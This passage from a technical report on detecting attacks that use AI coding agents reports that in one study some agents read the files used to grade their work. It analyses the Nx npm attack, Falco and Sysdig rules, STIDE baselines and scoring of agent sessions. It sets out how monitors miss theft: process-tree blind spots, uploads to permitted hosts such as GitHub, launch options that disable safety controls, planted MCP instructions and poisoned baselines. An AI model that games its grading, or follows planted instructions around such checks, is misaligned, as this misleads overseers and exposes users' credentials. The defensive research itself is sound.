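A monitor that raised an alarm at line 5 and stopped the whole installation would have prevented the upload, because the script waits for the agents to finish before it uploads anything. The copy that Kurmi published allows each agent up to 200 seconds. *Nx npm Packages Compromised in Supply Chain Attack Weaponizing AI CLI Tools* (Gooding, Brown and van der Zee, 2025) reports a limit ten times as long, about 33 minutes, in the main Nx package.

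However, between half and two-thirds of the victims had no agent installed, so the step in line 5 never happened on their machines. Three other steps, each odd for an install script, did not depend on an agent. The script looked for all three agents by name (line 4), ran `gh` if it was installed (line 9) and changed the shell's start-up file (line 11). The lookups identify this attack almost uniquely, but an attacker could remove them with a small change to the script. The change to the start-up file is less distinctive, because installers for developer tools sometimes add a line there, but a rule that flags such changes could apply to many other attacks.

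None of these accounts measures how often legitimate install scripts do the same things, so the false-positive rate is unknown. It is probably low for line 5, though a package that installs an agent and starts it once to check that it works could cause a false alarm.

A monitor that follows only the agent and its descendants would have missed the theft, because the agent's task was to list file paths and its parent, process 301, read and uploaded the files. The record for process 305 and its descendants would show a file search and a new text file in `/tmp`, but no private key being opened and no connection to GitHub.

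### Reads across unrelated credentials

Different programs normally read an SSH key, a project's `.env` file and a cryptocurrency wallet. A process that opens all three within a second is suspicious even if each read has an innocent explanation. A rule could therefore count how many kinds of credential a process opens in a short time.

Some legitimate programs, such as backup software and malware scanners, would trigger it. After the attack, GitGuardian released a tool that checks a developer's machine for files the script may have taken, and this tool has to search many of the same places. An operator can exempt such programs by name because there are few of them on any one machine.

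The rule would have missed most victims of this attack. The script produces the burst of reads in lines 13 and 14 only when it has a file list, and only 95 of the 366 targeted machines in GitGuardian's data had one. Wiz found that many of the searches covered only Nx's own folder, so the script took 14 or 15 harmless files. Without a useful list, the script itself opened only one credential file, `.npmrc`. That read looks normal because npm is also a `node` program and reads the same file.

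The script also got the GitHub token without a suspicious read. It ran `gh`, which fetched its own stored token as it normally does and passed it to the script through a pipe. A rule that flags unfamiliar programs opening credential files would miss this, so a monitor has to check which process started `gh`.

### Sending stolen data to GitHub

Line 15 is the first connection that carries stolen data, but it goes to GitHub, which developers' machines contact all day to fetch code, publish changes and download tools. AgentSpy's list of permitted hosts would have to include GitHub for most coding tasks. The `connect` call contains only a numeric address, so it doesn't show which account or repository receives the data. Even the account name would have looked normal, because it was the victim's own.

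Wiz believes the attacker chose GitHub to avoid setting up a server that investigators could trace. Because it relied on GitHub, the script uploaded nothing unless it could get a GitHub token from `gh`. Wiz suspects that an unknown number of other users ran the script without losing data this way.

StepSecurity's tool flagged the calls to GitHub. Kurmi says a legitimate package installation should not make them, so the alert depended on both the destination and what the machine was doing. This kind of check is easier on a build machine, which repeats the same few steps, than on a laptop. The rule would need exceptions, because some legitimate install scripts download compiled files from GitHub. The result comes from one run that StepSecurity chose to publish, and the company gave no false-alarm rate.

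Unlike in the AgentSight example, the size of the upload would not have matched that of a stolen file. The Nx script put each file's contents through four successive rounds of base64, a text encoding that turns every 3 bytes into 4. A 1,000-byte key therefore takes up about 3,160 bytes, and it was sent in the same upload as everything else.

The clearest sign was the creation of a new public repository during a package installation. A monitor could find that in the request, if it captured the traffic inside `node` before encryption, or in GitHub's security log, where the advisory directed users. But many of the repositories belonged to employees' personal accounts, outside their employers' view. Wiz notified more than 50 large organisations, and the vast majority had not known about the attack.

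Even a late alert would have been useful. Wiz found that almost 90 per cent of the stolen GitHub tokens still worked on the morning of 28 August, more than 24 hours after GitHub had taken down the repositories. Attackers began making private repositories public that day. A company that learned of the upload on the 27th could have revoked its tokens before the attackers used them to do this.

Attackers have kept using GitHub to carry out stolen data. Microsoft (2026) lists it among three channels in a campaign against npm packages.

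### Later attacks without an install script as the parent

In February 2026, attackers published two malicious versions of a VS Code extension for Trivy, a security scanner. GCVE's *MAL-2026-2230* (2026), a public record of the malicious extension, describes an attempt to run AI tools with a prompt to gather sensitive information and publish it through GitHub. VPNCentral's *Aqua Trivy Extension Hit by AI-Powered Supply Chain Attack* reports that the code ran when a developer opened a project and targeted five agents. An editor is a normal parent process for an agent, so the install-script rule would not have raised an alarm, but several different agents starting at once would still be unusual. The blog stephane-robert.info reports that one version's prompt also included instructions to send the data out. The reads and the upload would then both occur inside the agents' process trees, unlike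 in the Nx attack. These accounts include no process records, so this comparison relies on descriptions of the code.

Another npm attack that month, SANDWORM_MODE, used agents already on the machine, so it did not need to start one. The Hacker News' *Malicious npm Packages Harvest Crypto Keys, CI Secrets, and API Tokens* (2026) describes how it added a malicious MCP server, a program that offers tools to an agent, to their settings. The tools carried hidden instructions to read SSH keys, cloud credentials, `.npmrc` and `.env` files and copy them to a local folder. The developer would start the agent as usual, so its parent process would look normal. The reads would be easier to recognise than in the Nx attack, because the instructions named specific credential files and the agent itself would open them. On developers' machines, the malware waited two to four days before changing the settings,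 by which time a monitor would have little reason to connect the agent's behaviour with the installation.

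## Sysdig's detection rules for Claude Code, Gemini CLI and Codex CLI

In March 2026, the security company Sysdig released detection rules for three coding agents: Anthropic's Claude Code, Google's Gemini CLI and OpenAI's Codex CLI. Before writing the rules, its researchers recorded the system calls that each agent makes.

*AI coding agents are running on your machines* (Hernández and Lo Prete, 2026) describes a session in which an agent went through its working loop five times in ten seconds. In each round, the agent started a bash shell that ran one command and exited. The developer saw a single answer, while the kernel recorded several outbound connections, a process tree several levels deep and 64 `execve` calls, or about 13 program starts per round. Most of these presumably came from commands that started other programs, as a build or a test run does.

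The common server rule "alert when a shell starts" depends on shells being rare. In the recorded session, it would have raised five alarms in ten seconds, a rate of 1,800 an hour. An alarm raised by an attacker's shell would have looked like the others.

Limiting a shell-detection rule to certain parent programs doesn't separate an agent's normal shells from those an attacker caused. Falco, the open-source monitor on which Sysdig builds its rules, has a rule called "Run shell untrusted" that fires only when a program on an editable list starts a shell. If the agent were on the list, the rule would fire at every command the agent ran, and if it were not, the rule would not fire for any of the agent's shells, including those an attacker caused. Falco's maintainers warn that the rule can be noisy and suggest using the parent's running time to identify long-running applications, but this would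 not separate agents from servers because an agent session can also last for hours.

Two Sysdig articles favour rules for specific actions that an agent should rarely take, and Sysdig did not replace the shell rule with a baseline of normal agent behaviour. In the first article, Hernández and Lo Prete call such profiling promising but still a challenge. In the second, *Agentic AI Tooling*, published two months later, Magallon (2026) argues that traditional baselines do not work for agents because their behaviour varies too much from run to run. Magallon also suggests confining the agent to a container with few permissions and alerting when it tries to exceed them.

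### How a Falco rule works

A Falco rule has a condition that specifies which events match, an output message for the analyst, and a priority. The condition combines fields such as the event type, the program's name and the file's path. The event type is easy to forget, but according to Falco's documentation, a condition that specifies only a container and the program `bash` would match every system call the shell makes, not just its start.

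The priority records how serious a match is. Falco's guidelines suggest WARNING for an unauthorised read and NOTICE for unexpected behaviour such as a new shell. A rule can also have exceptions. In *Falco Rules Now Support Exceptions*, Stemm gives the example of a rule against changing program files. Its exception names both the program and the file, so a web server can change its own file but no others.

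The rule below is an untested example in Falco's syntax. It is meant to detect when an agent, or any process descended from one, opens a private SSH key.

```yaml
- rule: Agent process opens private key
  desc: A coding agent or its descendant opened an SSH private key
  condition: >
    evt.type in (open, openat, openat2)
    and evt.is_open_read = true
    and fd.num >= 0
    and fd.name glob "/home/*/.ssh/id_*"
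    and not fd.name endswith ".pub"
    and (proc.name in (claude, codex)
         or proc.aname in (claude, codex))
  exceptions:
    - name: git_over_ssh
      fields: [proc.name, proc.pname]
      comps: [=, =]
      values:
        - [ssh, git]
  output: >
    Agent process opened a private key
    (file=%fd.name program=%proc.name parent=%proc.pname)
  priority: WARNING
```

The test `fd.num >= 0` limits the rule to calls that succeeded and returned a descriptor. Files ending in `.pub` hold public keys, which are not secret. The field `proc.aname` covers the names of all the process's ancestors. The rule also checks the process's own name, because agents open some files without starting a command.

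In the invented trace below, Claude Code first fetches code and then runs a script that steals a key.

```
1 [401] execve("/bin/bash", ["bash", "-c", "git fetch"], ...)    = 0
2 [401] execve("/usr/bin/git", ["git", "fetch"], ...)            = 0
3 [402] execve("/usr/bin/ssh", ["ssh", <host, command>], ...)    = 0
4 [402] openat(AT_FDCWD, "/home/dev/.ssh/id_ed25519", O_RDONLY)  = 4
5 [403] execve("/bin/bash", ["bash", "refresh.sh"], ...)         = 0
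6 [404] execve("/usr/bin/curl", [...], ...)                      = 0
7 [404] openat(AT_FDCWD, "/home/dev/.ssh/id_rsa", O_RDONLY)      = -1 ENOENT
8 [404] openat(AT_FDCWD, "/home/dev/.ssh/id_ed25519", O_RDONLY)  = 3
9 [404] connect(5, 203.0.113.9:443)                              = 0
```

Only lines 4, 7 and 8 have the right event type. Line 4 meets the whole condition, since `ssh` opens a private key and has Claude Code among its ancestors, but the exception prevents an alert because the parent of `ssh` is `git`. Line 7 doesn't match because the call failed, as the file doesn't exist. Falco can also report failed attempts, and its directory traversal rule does. Line 8 triggers an alert because `curl` is not in the exception. This event comes before the connection in line 9, but the rule only reports it, so `curl` still connects.

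The exception applies no matter which server `git` contacts, so the rule would not trigger if an agent used the key to send code to an attacker.

Magallon's article presents a similar rule as illustrative and not ready for production. The rule identifies an agent by the text "ai-agent" in the name of its container image, so it would miss an agent running directly on a developer's laptop. It matches any file ending in `.env` and has no exceptions. Many applications load such a file when they start, so an agent running their tests could trigger the rule. The rule also uses `evt.dir`, a field that Falco has deprecated and now warns about.

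### Recognising an agent among other programs

The example rule leaves out Gemini CLI because the process name may not identify it. Gemini CLI is a script that runs inside `node`, the machine's shared Node.js program. The same program runs npm and many projects' tests, and it ran the malicious script in the Nx attack. A rule that treated every `node` process as an agent would also match much of a JavaScript developer's ordinary work.

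The other two agents are easier to recognise, but each needs its own test. Claude Code runs as a program bundled with Bun, another system for running JavaScript, and its path depends on how the user installed it. Codex CLI is a standalone program compiled from Rust, with its own path. Hernández and Lo Prete had to identify the details of each installation before any of their rules could work.

They did not publish that map, but a rule from Elastic, another security company, suggests what it involves. *GenAI CLI Started with Unsafe Permission Bypass* identifies Gemini CLI by its process name or by its package name in the arguments to `node`. For Claude Code it also checks several installation folders, and for Codex it lists seven process names. Someone has to update these lists whenever a vendor changes its installer, and the rule does not recognise a copy of an agent if its name and path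 are both unlisted.

Sysdig has since moved the task of identifying the agent out of the individual rules. Sysdig's *Reference Library for Coding Agent Falco Threat Detection Rules* describes a field that holds the agent's name. The software identifies the agent once, when its program starts, and ties the processes below it to the same session. A rule can then test one field for all three agents. However, if the software fails to recognise an agent at the start, every rule that relies on the field will miss that agent for the whole session.

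### The four groups of rules

Hernández and Lo Prete describe what triggers each group of rules but do not publish the rules' conditions, so the legitimate uses in the table are partly inferred from their descriptions.

| Group | Trigger | When it fires | Legitimate use that could trigger it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Installation | A package manager, download tool or installer starts a process that matches an agent's installation | Before the agent has done anything | A developer installing an agent |
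| Outside access to an agent's configuration | A process outside the agent's own family reads or writes files in `~/.claude/`, `~/.gemini/` or `~/.codex/` | When the process accesses the files, before it can use a stolen token | A backup, or a developer editing the settings |
| Sensitive-file read by an agent | An agent's process reads a file such as a private key | At the read, usually before the data leaves | Fetching code over SSH |
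| Launch with safety controls off | The agent's command line contains an option that disables its permission prompts or sandbox | At launch, before the agent acts | An automated build in an isolated container |

The installation rule is informational. A company that bans agents can treat each alert as a violation, while others can use the alerts to keep an inventory of installed agents.

An agent's configuration directory holds access tokens for the model provider, and any program run by the user running the agent can read it. A thief could use a token to read past conversations or hide communication with malware among normal model requests. Hernández and Lo Prete cite SesameOp, malware documented by Microsoft in July 2025 that received commands through an OpenAI API.

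The configuration rule might also have caught SANDWORM_MODE, the npm malware that added a malicious MCP server to agents' settings. If the settings file was in one of the three directories, the alert would have come before the agent read any keys. But the rule ignores the agent's own process family, so it would not fire if an attacker tricked the agent into reading its own token. The sensitive-file rule would have to detect that, and it could do so only if its unpublished list of paths includes the directory.

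The sensitive-file rule probably needs the most exceptions, because agents have many good reasons to read project secrets. Falco's general rule for sensitive files, "Read sensitive file untrusted", already needs frequent adjustment. Sysdig's *Falco Changelog 2025* (2025) lists four changes made to it in October 2025 to reduce false positives.

The launch rule is the simplest of the four and leaves the most time to react. It matters because each agent enforces its safety controls within its own process, so anyone who can change how the agent starts may be able to turn them off. The rule examines only the command line, so it misses settings saved in a file, which can have the same effect. Sysdig's newer fields cover settings files by including the permission mode in force, but the software usually reads that mode from the session transcript, which the agent itself writes.

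Elastic's rule covers the same behaviour, and its condition is published. According to its documentation, automated builds and scripts that routinely use these options will trigger an alert at every start. The rule searches the logs only once every five minutes. One copy of the Nx script limited the agent to 200 seconds, so the alert could have arrived after the agent had finished.

In the Nx attack, Sysdig's launch rule could have fired as soon as the script started Claude Code. The sensitive-file rule would have had nothing to detect, because the agent only listed file paths and its parent process read the files. None of the four rules would have helped on the many machines without an agent. Sysdig's "Sensitive File Access Attempt Detected During Package Install" rule, added in October 2025, fits those cases better because it does not depend on an agent. Sysdig adjusted it four weeks later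 to reduce false positives.

### The signature of a remote-controlled shell

Remote-controlled shells are not among the four groups because Sysdig already had rules for them. *Runtime security for AI coding agents* (Carter, 2026) presents the new rules as an addition to Sysdig's existing ones, and Hernández and Lo Prete expect the older rules to work on agents unchanged.

An attacker who wants to type commands on a victim's machine can make that machine connect to the attacker's own and attach a shell to the connection. The classic signature is a shell whose standard input and output both refer to a network connection:

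```
1 [501] connect(3, 203.0.113.9:443)        = 0
2 [501] dup2(3, 0)                         = 0
3 [501] dup2(3, 1)                         = 1
4 [501] execve("/bin/sh", ["sh"], ...)     = 0
```

Lines 2 and 3 point standard input and output (descriptors 0 and 1) to the connection, so the shell in line 4 takes commands from the remote machine and sends the results back. An agent's ordinary shell usually writes its output to a pipe that leads back to the agent, so this signature works much better on agents than a rule that fires whenever a shell starts.

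Falco's rule for this matches calls of the `dup` family, such as those in lines 2 and 3, so it can fire before the shell has run any commands. It applies only inside containers. The Falco project warns that the rule may generate noise and suggests tuning it by process ancestry or container image.

Some remote-controlled shells don't match the signature because another program holds the network connection and passes text to and from the shell, for example through pipes. Sysdig added separate rules for several such arrangements in January and February 2025, according to its *Falco Rules Changelog* (2025).

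These rules are harder to apply to agents because a coding agent, like an attacker's program, receives commands over a network connection and exchanges data with shells through pipes. To tell them apart, a rule has to identify the agent or the connection's destination. The changelogs don't cover how Sysdig's rules do this, but they show that Sysdig changed one of the pipe rules to reduce false positives on the day it added the rule, and again on 23 December.

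### No published error rates

Hernández and Lo Prete call the four behaviours high-confidence indicators and write that Sysdig tuned the rules on production workloads, but they give no true-positive or false-positive rate. Sysdig supplies the rules only to Sysdig Secure customers, which makes independent testing harder. King and colleagues measured Falco's default rules on agent sessions, but those are a different set.

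The changelogs are the best public evidence of how much upkeep these rules need. For example, Sysdig changed its "Reverse Shell Detected" rule on 12, 16 and 19 December 2025, each time to reduce false positives. The entries suggest that legitimate activity had set off the rule, but they don't record how often. Frequent changes may also reflect diligent maintenance and many customers. The 2025 entries predate the agent rules, so they aren't evidence of how well those rules perform.

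### Falco's own rules for agents

In July 2025, the Falco project maintained 90 rules, and none of the 25 in its standard package was specific to AI agents. The project has since released Prempti, an experimental tool with its own rules for these agents. *Introducing Prempti* (2026), published by CNCF, the foundation that hosts Falco, lists support for Claude Code on Linux, macOS and Windows, with Codex planned.

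Prempti checks tool calls instead of system calls. Grasso, in *Introducing Prempti*, explains that it intercepts each tool call before the agent carries it out, then allows it, blocks it or asks the user. A monitoring mode only records the results, and Grasso recommends starting with that to tune the rules before blocking anything. The default rules cover six areas:

- access to files outside the project folder
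- access to sensitive paths, such as SSH keys and `.env` files
- attempts to disable the agent's sandbox
- known threats, including credential theft and remote-controlled shells
- malicious changes to MCP settings and to files that define the agent's commands
- ways of gaining lasting access.

Because Prempti acts before the command runs, it can prevent a theft that a Falco rule on system calls would only report. It also works on macOS, which most of the machines infected in the Nx attack were running. But it checks only what the agent declares. In the trace of the stolen key, Prempti would receive the commands `git fetch` and `bash refresh.sh`, but not the later system call in which `curl` opens the key. Similarly, if an agent compiles and runs a malicious program, Prempti's rules cover the two commands but not what the program does. Grasso, who gives this example, recommends Falco's kernel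 monitoring for the program's behavior.

Sysdig's newer rule fields include the tool call as the agent declared it and a session identifier that links that call to the system calls. An analyst with both records could connect `bash refresh.sh` to the `curl` process that opened the key.

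## Learning normal behaviour from short sequences of system calls

Sysdig chose signature rules over a behavioural baseline, the record of normal activity that other detectors use. Early baselines mostly profiled users from logs of their activity. *A Sense of Self for Unix Processes* (Forrest, Hofmeyr and colleagues, 1996) instead profiled programs by the order of their system calls.

The idea came from the immune system, which can attack a germ it has never encountered because it distinguishes the body's own molecules from foreign ones, largely by means of peptides, short fragments of protein. The researchers wanted something equally small and common in a running program and chose short sequences of system calls.

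The researchers monitored programs that run with the administrator's authority, because a flaw in one can give an attacker control of the whole machine. These programs also tend to do one limited job, which makes their normal behaviour easier to record. The main test program was `sendmail`, which sends and receives mail. The researchers used strace to record it handling 112 test messages. The messages varied in length, content and delivery, and produced over 1.5 million calls. In a plot of 10,000 calls, almost no new patterns appeared after the first 3,000.

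A baseline depends on this levelling-off, because a program that kept producing new patterns would keep setting off false alarms. The set of normal patterns must also be small compared with the set of possible ones, or an attack's patterns would probably count as normal too. *Intrusion Detection using Sequences of System Calls* (Hofmeyr, Forrest and Somayaji, 1998) described the normal behaviour of `sendmail` with 1,318 sequences of ten calls, out of about 10^17 that the 53 kinds of call in its normal traces could form.

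### The method step by step

The 1998 method became known as STIDE, short for "sequence time-delay embedding". It first slides a window of k calls along traces of normal runs, one call at a time, and stores each distinct sequence. It then slides the same window along a new trace and counts the windows whose sequences are not stored. The mismatch rate is this count divided by the total number of windows in the new trace.

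Suppose that k is 3 and a program's normal trace has eight calls:

```
openat, read, mmap, close, openat, read, write, close
```

A trace of L calls contains L − k + 1 windows, so this one contains six. All six are different, and the detector stores them:

```
1  openat  read    mmap
2  read    mmap    close
3  mmap    close   openat
4  close   openat  read
5  openat  read    write
6  read    write   close
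```

In a later run, the program makes a `connect` call before it writes:

```
openat, read, mmap, close, openat, read, connect, write, close
```

The new trace has seven windows. The first four are in the store, but the last three are not:

```
5  openat   read     connect
6  read     connect  write
7  connect  write    close
```

The mismatch rate is 3/7, or 43 per cent. A foreign call in the middle of a trace falls into k windows, so it causes several mismatches. But three mismatches in a trace of 10,000 calls would give a rate of only 0.03 per cent. Averaging over a long run can therefore hide a short attack, and a server that runs for weeks has no complete trace to average over.

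Hofmeyr and colleagues dealt with this by measuring the distance between each unseen sequence and the closest stored one, which is the number of positions in which they differ. In the example, window 5 differs from the stored `openat, read, write` in one position, and window 7 differs from `read, write, close` in one. Window 6 differs from its closest stored sequence in two. The largest of these distances, divided by k, gives an anomaly signal of 2/3, or 0.67, however long the trace is.

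In 1999, *Detecting Intrusions Using System Calls*, by Warrender, Forrest and Pearlmutter, used a simpler measure. It counts the mismatches among the last 20 windows and raises an alarm when the count reaches a threshold. The extra `connect` would give a count of 3. The measure works if an attack's mismatches come close together, as they did in all the real intrusions the team had studied.

The 1996 version stored pairs of calls instead of whole sequences. For each call, it recorded which calls could follow it one place later, two places later and so on. In the paper's own example, also with eight calls, changing one call gives 4 mismatches out of a possible 18, or 22 per cent.

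### Attacks detected and false alarms

The two papers tested real attacks on `sendmail` and the printing program `lpr`, and the 1998 paper also tested attacks on a file-transfer server. The mismatch rates in the table are not directly comparable because the 1996 rate counts pairs and the 1998 rate counts whole sequences.

| Test | Mismatches, 1996 (window of 6) | Mismatches, 1998 (sequences of 10) | Anomaly signal, 1998 |
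|---|---|---|---|
| `sendmail`: overflow through a long log message | 1.5–4.2% | 17–30% | 0.7 |
| `sendmail`: appending a message to a protected file | 4.1% | 25% | 0.6 |
| `sendmail`: mail to the "decode" address | 0.3% | 1–2% | 0.2–0.5 |
| `lpr`: overwriting another user's file | 1.4% | 9% | 0.5 |
| File-transfer server: running programs as administrator | Not tested | 38% | 0.7 |
| `sendmail`: two attacks that failed | 0.4–1.7% | 22–33% | 0.6 |
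| `sendmail`: mail forwarded in a circle (a fault, not an attack) | 1.8% | 10–18% | 0.4–0.6 |

In the overflow attack, part of the message replaces some of the running program's code and attaches an administrator's shell to a network port. The new code makes system calls in an order that `sendmail` doesn't normally use. The "decode" attack was harder to detect, probably because it uses an existing feature of older installations, which passed mail for the "decode" address to a program that unpacks files. The attacker used that program to overwrite a file.

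These tests could not measure false alarms, because the team had added every pattern from its normal test messages to the database. To measure false alarms, Hofmeyr and colleagues recorded `lpr` in everyday use on 77 machines at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). They collected 2,766 print jobs in two weeks, repeatedly built a baseline from up to 700 randomly chosen jobs, and tested it on jobs left out of the baseline. With 700 jobs, the detector raised about one false alarm per 100 print jobs, or two a day. Doubling the baseline to 1,400 jobs halved that rate.

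The researchers set the alarm threshold so that the detector would catch the only printing attack they had. The test therefore doesn't independently measure the true-positive rate, and catching a subtler attack could require a lower threshold and cause more false alarms.

A baseline built from the earliest 700 jobs did better, with six false alarms in the remaining 2,066. Three occurred because a machine lacked a file that `lpr` needed to reach the printing service, and three because someone printed a file through a link. Hofmeyr and colleagues argue that the three caused by the missing file should not count as errors, since an administrator would want to know about the fault. That is fair for a tool that monitors system health, but an analyst looking for intruders would still have had to investigate all six.

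The same version of `lpr` had different baselines at different sites. Only 29 per cent of the sequences recorded at MIT also appeared at the University of New Mexico, although both baselines detected the attack. A vendor therefore can't supply a complete baseline, and each site has to record its own. The researchers saw this variation as an advantage, because one site may detect an attack that another misses.

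### Discarding the arguments

STIDE uses only the names of the calls. It ignores their arguments, so it cannot distinguish the two simplified traces below:

```
openat("shop/main.py")               read   write(<pipe>)
openat("/home/dev/.ssh/id_ed25519")  read   write(<network connection>)
```

The first reads a source file and the second sends out a private key. Without arguments, both become `openat, read, write`, which is already in the example store, so neither causes a mismatch. The earlier trace stood out only because the program had to open a new connection, but an agent's connection to its model provider is often already open.

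The researchers left out the system calls' arguments to find out how much the simplest method could do. Intrusions can resemble normal sequences closely enough to escape detection.

Some later systems included the arguments that earlier ones had left out, and *The Evolution of System-call Monitoring* (Forrest, Hofmeyr and Somayaji, 2008) reviews several of them. Tandon and Chan combined rules about sequences with rules about arguments and detected more attacks, but their system ran four to ten times more slowly. Kruegel and colleagues ignored the order of calls and modelled only the arguments, for example the usual length of a text argument and the characters in it. Their method worked mainly on overflow attacks, which tend to put unusual text into arguments. The path to a stolen key is short and ordinary, so a record of which files the program normally opens would be more useful for detecting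 the theft than a model of length and characters.

Warrender and colleagues compared STIDE with three alternatives: a version that also treats rare sequences as suspicious, a program that learns rules for predicting the next call, and a hidden Markov model, which represents a program as a set of unseen states with probabilities of moving between them. At thresholds that caught at least 95 per cent of the attacks on average, the version that flagged rare sequences had the most false alarms. None of the other three methods was consistently best. The Markov model took about two months to train on the largest data set, while the others took a few hours. False-alarm rates varied more between monitored programs than between methods, which suggests that the choice of what to monitor matters more than the choice of method.

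Warrender and colleagues counted false alarms per window. They estimated that a trace is often about a thousand calls long, so a rate of one false alarm per thousand windows would flag roughly every normal trace.

Modern detectors must also handle several processes running at once. If a monitor records all their calls in one list, neighbouring calls may come from unrelated programs, and a window of consecutive calls may then reflect only their timing. An agent that runs a build and a test together would produce such a list. In *A Resource-Aware Behavior Reconstruction and Hierarchical Semantic Learning Framework*, Tao, Tang and colleagues (2026) regroup the calls by the file, connection or other resource that they act on. Their detector caught 99.2 per cent of attacks and flagged 0.46 per cent of benign runs. Other results in the paper suggest that the test set had about 390 benign runs,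 so this would be roughly two false alarms. But the detector learns from labelled attacks as well as normal runs, so it loses part of the main advantage of learning only normal behaviour, which is that nobody needs to know the attack beforehand.

### From a fixed program to an agent

In 1996, Forrest and colleagues expected a program's sequences of system calls to be stable because the code of most programs doesn't change while they run, and system calls occur at fixed places in it. Their 2008 review describes researchers who derived the permitted sequences from the program's code, so that no legitimate run could cause a false alarm.

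An agent's code sets no such useful limit. It runs whatever command the model returns, so an analysis of the code would have to permit almost anything. The agent's actions in a given session depend on the user's prompt and on the files and web pages it reads. It may rename a function in one session, then install a database and download test data in the next.

Hofmeyr and colleagues chose to monitor programs rather than users partly because users do a wider range of things and change their habits over time. Profiles of users also had a reputation for false alarms. An agent's behaviour is varied in the same way, more like a user's than a mail server's. Magallon makes a similar objection to baselines for agents, that their behaviour varies too much between runs.

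An operator could instead keep a separate STIDE baseline for each program that the agent starts. `git` and `curl` are fixed programs, and a baseline for `git` might detect an attack that takes over `git` itself. But prompt injection usually leaves these programs intact. When an agent follows planted instructions and uses `curl` to upload a private key, `curl` can make the same sequence of calls as when it uploads a build.

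This undermines the 1996 method's other assumption, that exploiting a flaw in a program produces unusual sequences. Forrest and colleagues expected to miss an intruder who used another person's account. An agent following an attacker's instructions is much like that intruder, since it has a real user's permissions and runs legitimate programs. Researchers nevertheless applied STIDE to agents in 2026, in work on attacks against an agent's own memory and settings files.

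### What can still be profiled

A baseline for an agent can record larger units than short sequences of calls. The table uses the example of an agent that updates the software libraries in one project.

| What to record | Normal for this agent | What could set off a false alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Programs run | `git`, `npm`, `node` and a shell | A library that needs a compiler |
| Directories touched | The project folder, the package cache and system libraries | A tool that keeps its settings in the home folder |
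| Destinations | The model provider and the host that stores the code and packages | A library that downloads a file from its maker's site |
| Event rates | The usual number of files opened or connections made in a session | A major update that changes hundreds of files |

The first three can be read from `execve`, `openat` and `connect`, but only if the calls' arguments are recorded. A monitor usually has to get the host's name from another record, because `connect` takes a numeric address.

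Event rates are weak evidence by themselves. *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026), a study of how to find unauthorised agents on company computers, gives a precise reason. It describes a running program p by two sets of features:

x(p) = (β(p), ι(p))

Here β describes a program's behaviour, such as its process tree, command patterns and the number and timing of its connections, while ι identifies the software and the services it contacts. Two programs with the same β and different ι are "behavioural twins", and a detector that uses only β must classify them the same way. The paper's example is an agent that receives text from a model and passes commands to a shell. Replacing the model with a package index gives an ordinary automation script with the same behaviour.

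The argument also applies to two sessions of one agent, since an authorised upload and a theft can have identical event rates. A profile therefore has to include which files the agent opened and which hosts it contacted.

A profile can cover an agent's role, such as updating libraries, or a single task, such as updating one named library. Bühler and colleagues provide some evidence that tasks leave recognisable traces. AgentSpy can summarise each run as a graph of the commands it used, the files it touched and the hosts it contacted, and these graphs distinguished runs of different tasks in 92.2 per cent of comparisons. The comparisons didn't test theft detection, and a false-alarm rate can't be derived from them.

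The same analysis found activity unrelated to the task in 18 per cent of the runs that passed all their tests. In 7 per cent, the agent had read the files used to grade its work. A baseline that flagged such activity would raise alarms in sessions with no attacker. Some would be useful to the agent's owner, as the missing printer file was to the administrators at MIT, but they would take an analyst's time.

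A role profile can be built sooner than a task profile because there are more past runs to draw on, but it is less strict and allows more varied behaviour, including harmful behaviour. The operator should assign the profile in either case. If the agent's description of its task determined the profile, a planted instruction that changed the description could also change the limits.

*TraceAegis* (2025) looks for anomalies in tool calls instead, using each tool's input and output and the order of the calls. A network gateway can collect this data without access to the agent's prompts or reasoning. Tool calls are closer to the agent's task than system calls, so a baseline built from them has to cover fewer low-level details. But like Prempti's rules, it can miss what a script does while running.

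### A deviation score for a narrow agent

Suppose the library-updating agent is allowed to work in one repository and contact two hosts. These are its model provider and the company's code host, which also supplies its packages. The operator has records of 98 past sessions and believes none contained an attack. The agent fetches code without SSH keys.

One way to score a new session is to give each observation points according to how rarely it occurred before. If n of N past sessions contained the observation, its score is

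−log₂((n + 1) / (N + 2))

Adding 1 and 2 keeps the score finite for an observation that has never been seen before. Something that occurred in every session scores close to zero, and each halving of the estimated frequency adds one point. The figures below are invented and use N = 98.

| Observation | Past sessions | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Contacts the model provider | 98 | 0.01 |
| Contacts the code host | 98 | 0.01 |
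| Works in the repository | 98 | 0.01 |
| Runs `curl` | 24 | 2.00 |
| Opens more than 2,000 files | 4 | 4.32 |
| Opens a file in `~/.ssh` | 0 | 6.64 |
| Contacts any other host | 0 | 6.64 |

An ordinary session that uses `curl` to download a package from the code host scores about 2.0. If the agent follows a planted instruction and uses `curl` to open a private key and send it to an unknown host, the session scores 15.3 (2.00 + 6.64 + 6.64 plus the three small values). A legitimate session that uses `curl` to fetch release notes from a library's website scores 8.7. With an alarm threshold of 10, the detector flags only the theft.

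The sum treats the observations as independent, but `curl` and new hosts tend to appear together, so the score partly counts the same event twice. If the two-host limit is strict, a rule against other hosts would catch the theft without any score. The score is more useful for actions that are unusual but sometimes legitimate, such as opening thousands of files.

A broader role would make the same theft much harder to detect. Suppose a general-purpose coding agent ran `curl` in 74 of its 98 past sessions, opened files in `~/.ssh` in 74 and contacted other hosts in 49. These observations would score 0.42, 0.42 and 1.00, and the theft would score 1.9 in total, less than an ordinary session of the narrow agent. A finer profile could help, for instance by recording that `ssh` opens keys and `curl` doesn't, but it would need more past sessions to cover the normal combinations.

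The narrow profile also misses theft that stays within its limits. If the agent reads a password from the repository and uses `git` to send it to an attacker's account on the permitted code host, the session scores 0.04, the lowest possible score for this agent. The Nx attackers likewise sent their stolen data to GitHub.

The 98 past sessions also need checking, because an attack among them would become part of the profile of normal behaviour. Hofmeyr and colleagues could rule out an attack in their `lpr` data because the only printing attack they knew of needed a thousand print jobs in quick succession. An operator can't rule out planted instructions as easily, since one altered web page is enough to deliver them. Updating the profile automatically after every session would reduce false alarms when the agent's work changes, but it would also let an attacker introduce a new destination gradually.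 Warrender and colleagues warned of the same risk in an earlier detector that kept updating its profile.

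## An experiment comparing kernel and application evidence over 4,047 agent sessions

In September 2026, King and colleagues published an experiment that measures how much system calls add to application evidence. Application evidence is the list of tools available to the agent and its conversation with the user, the model and the tools. AgentSight had combined the two kinds of evidence in a single staged theft. King and colleagues ran an agent 4,047 times, with an attack in place in about 70 per cent of the sessions. They gave ten detectors the system calls, the application evidence or both.

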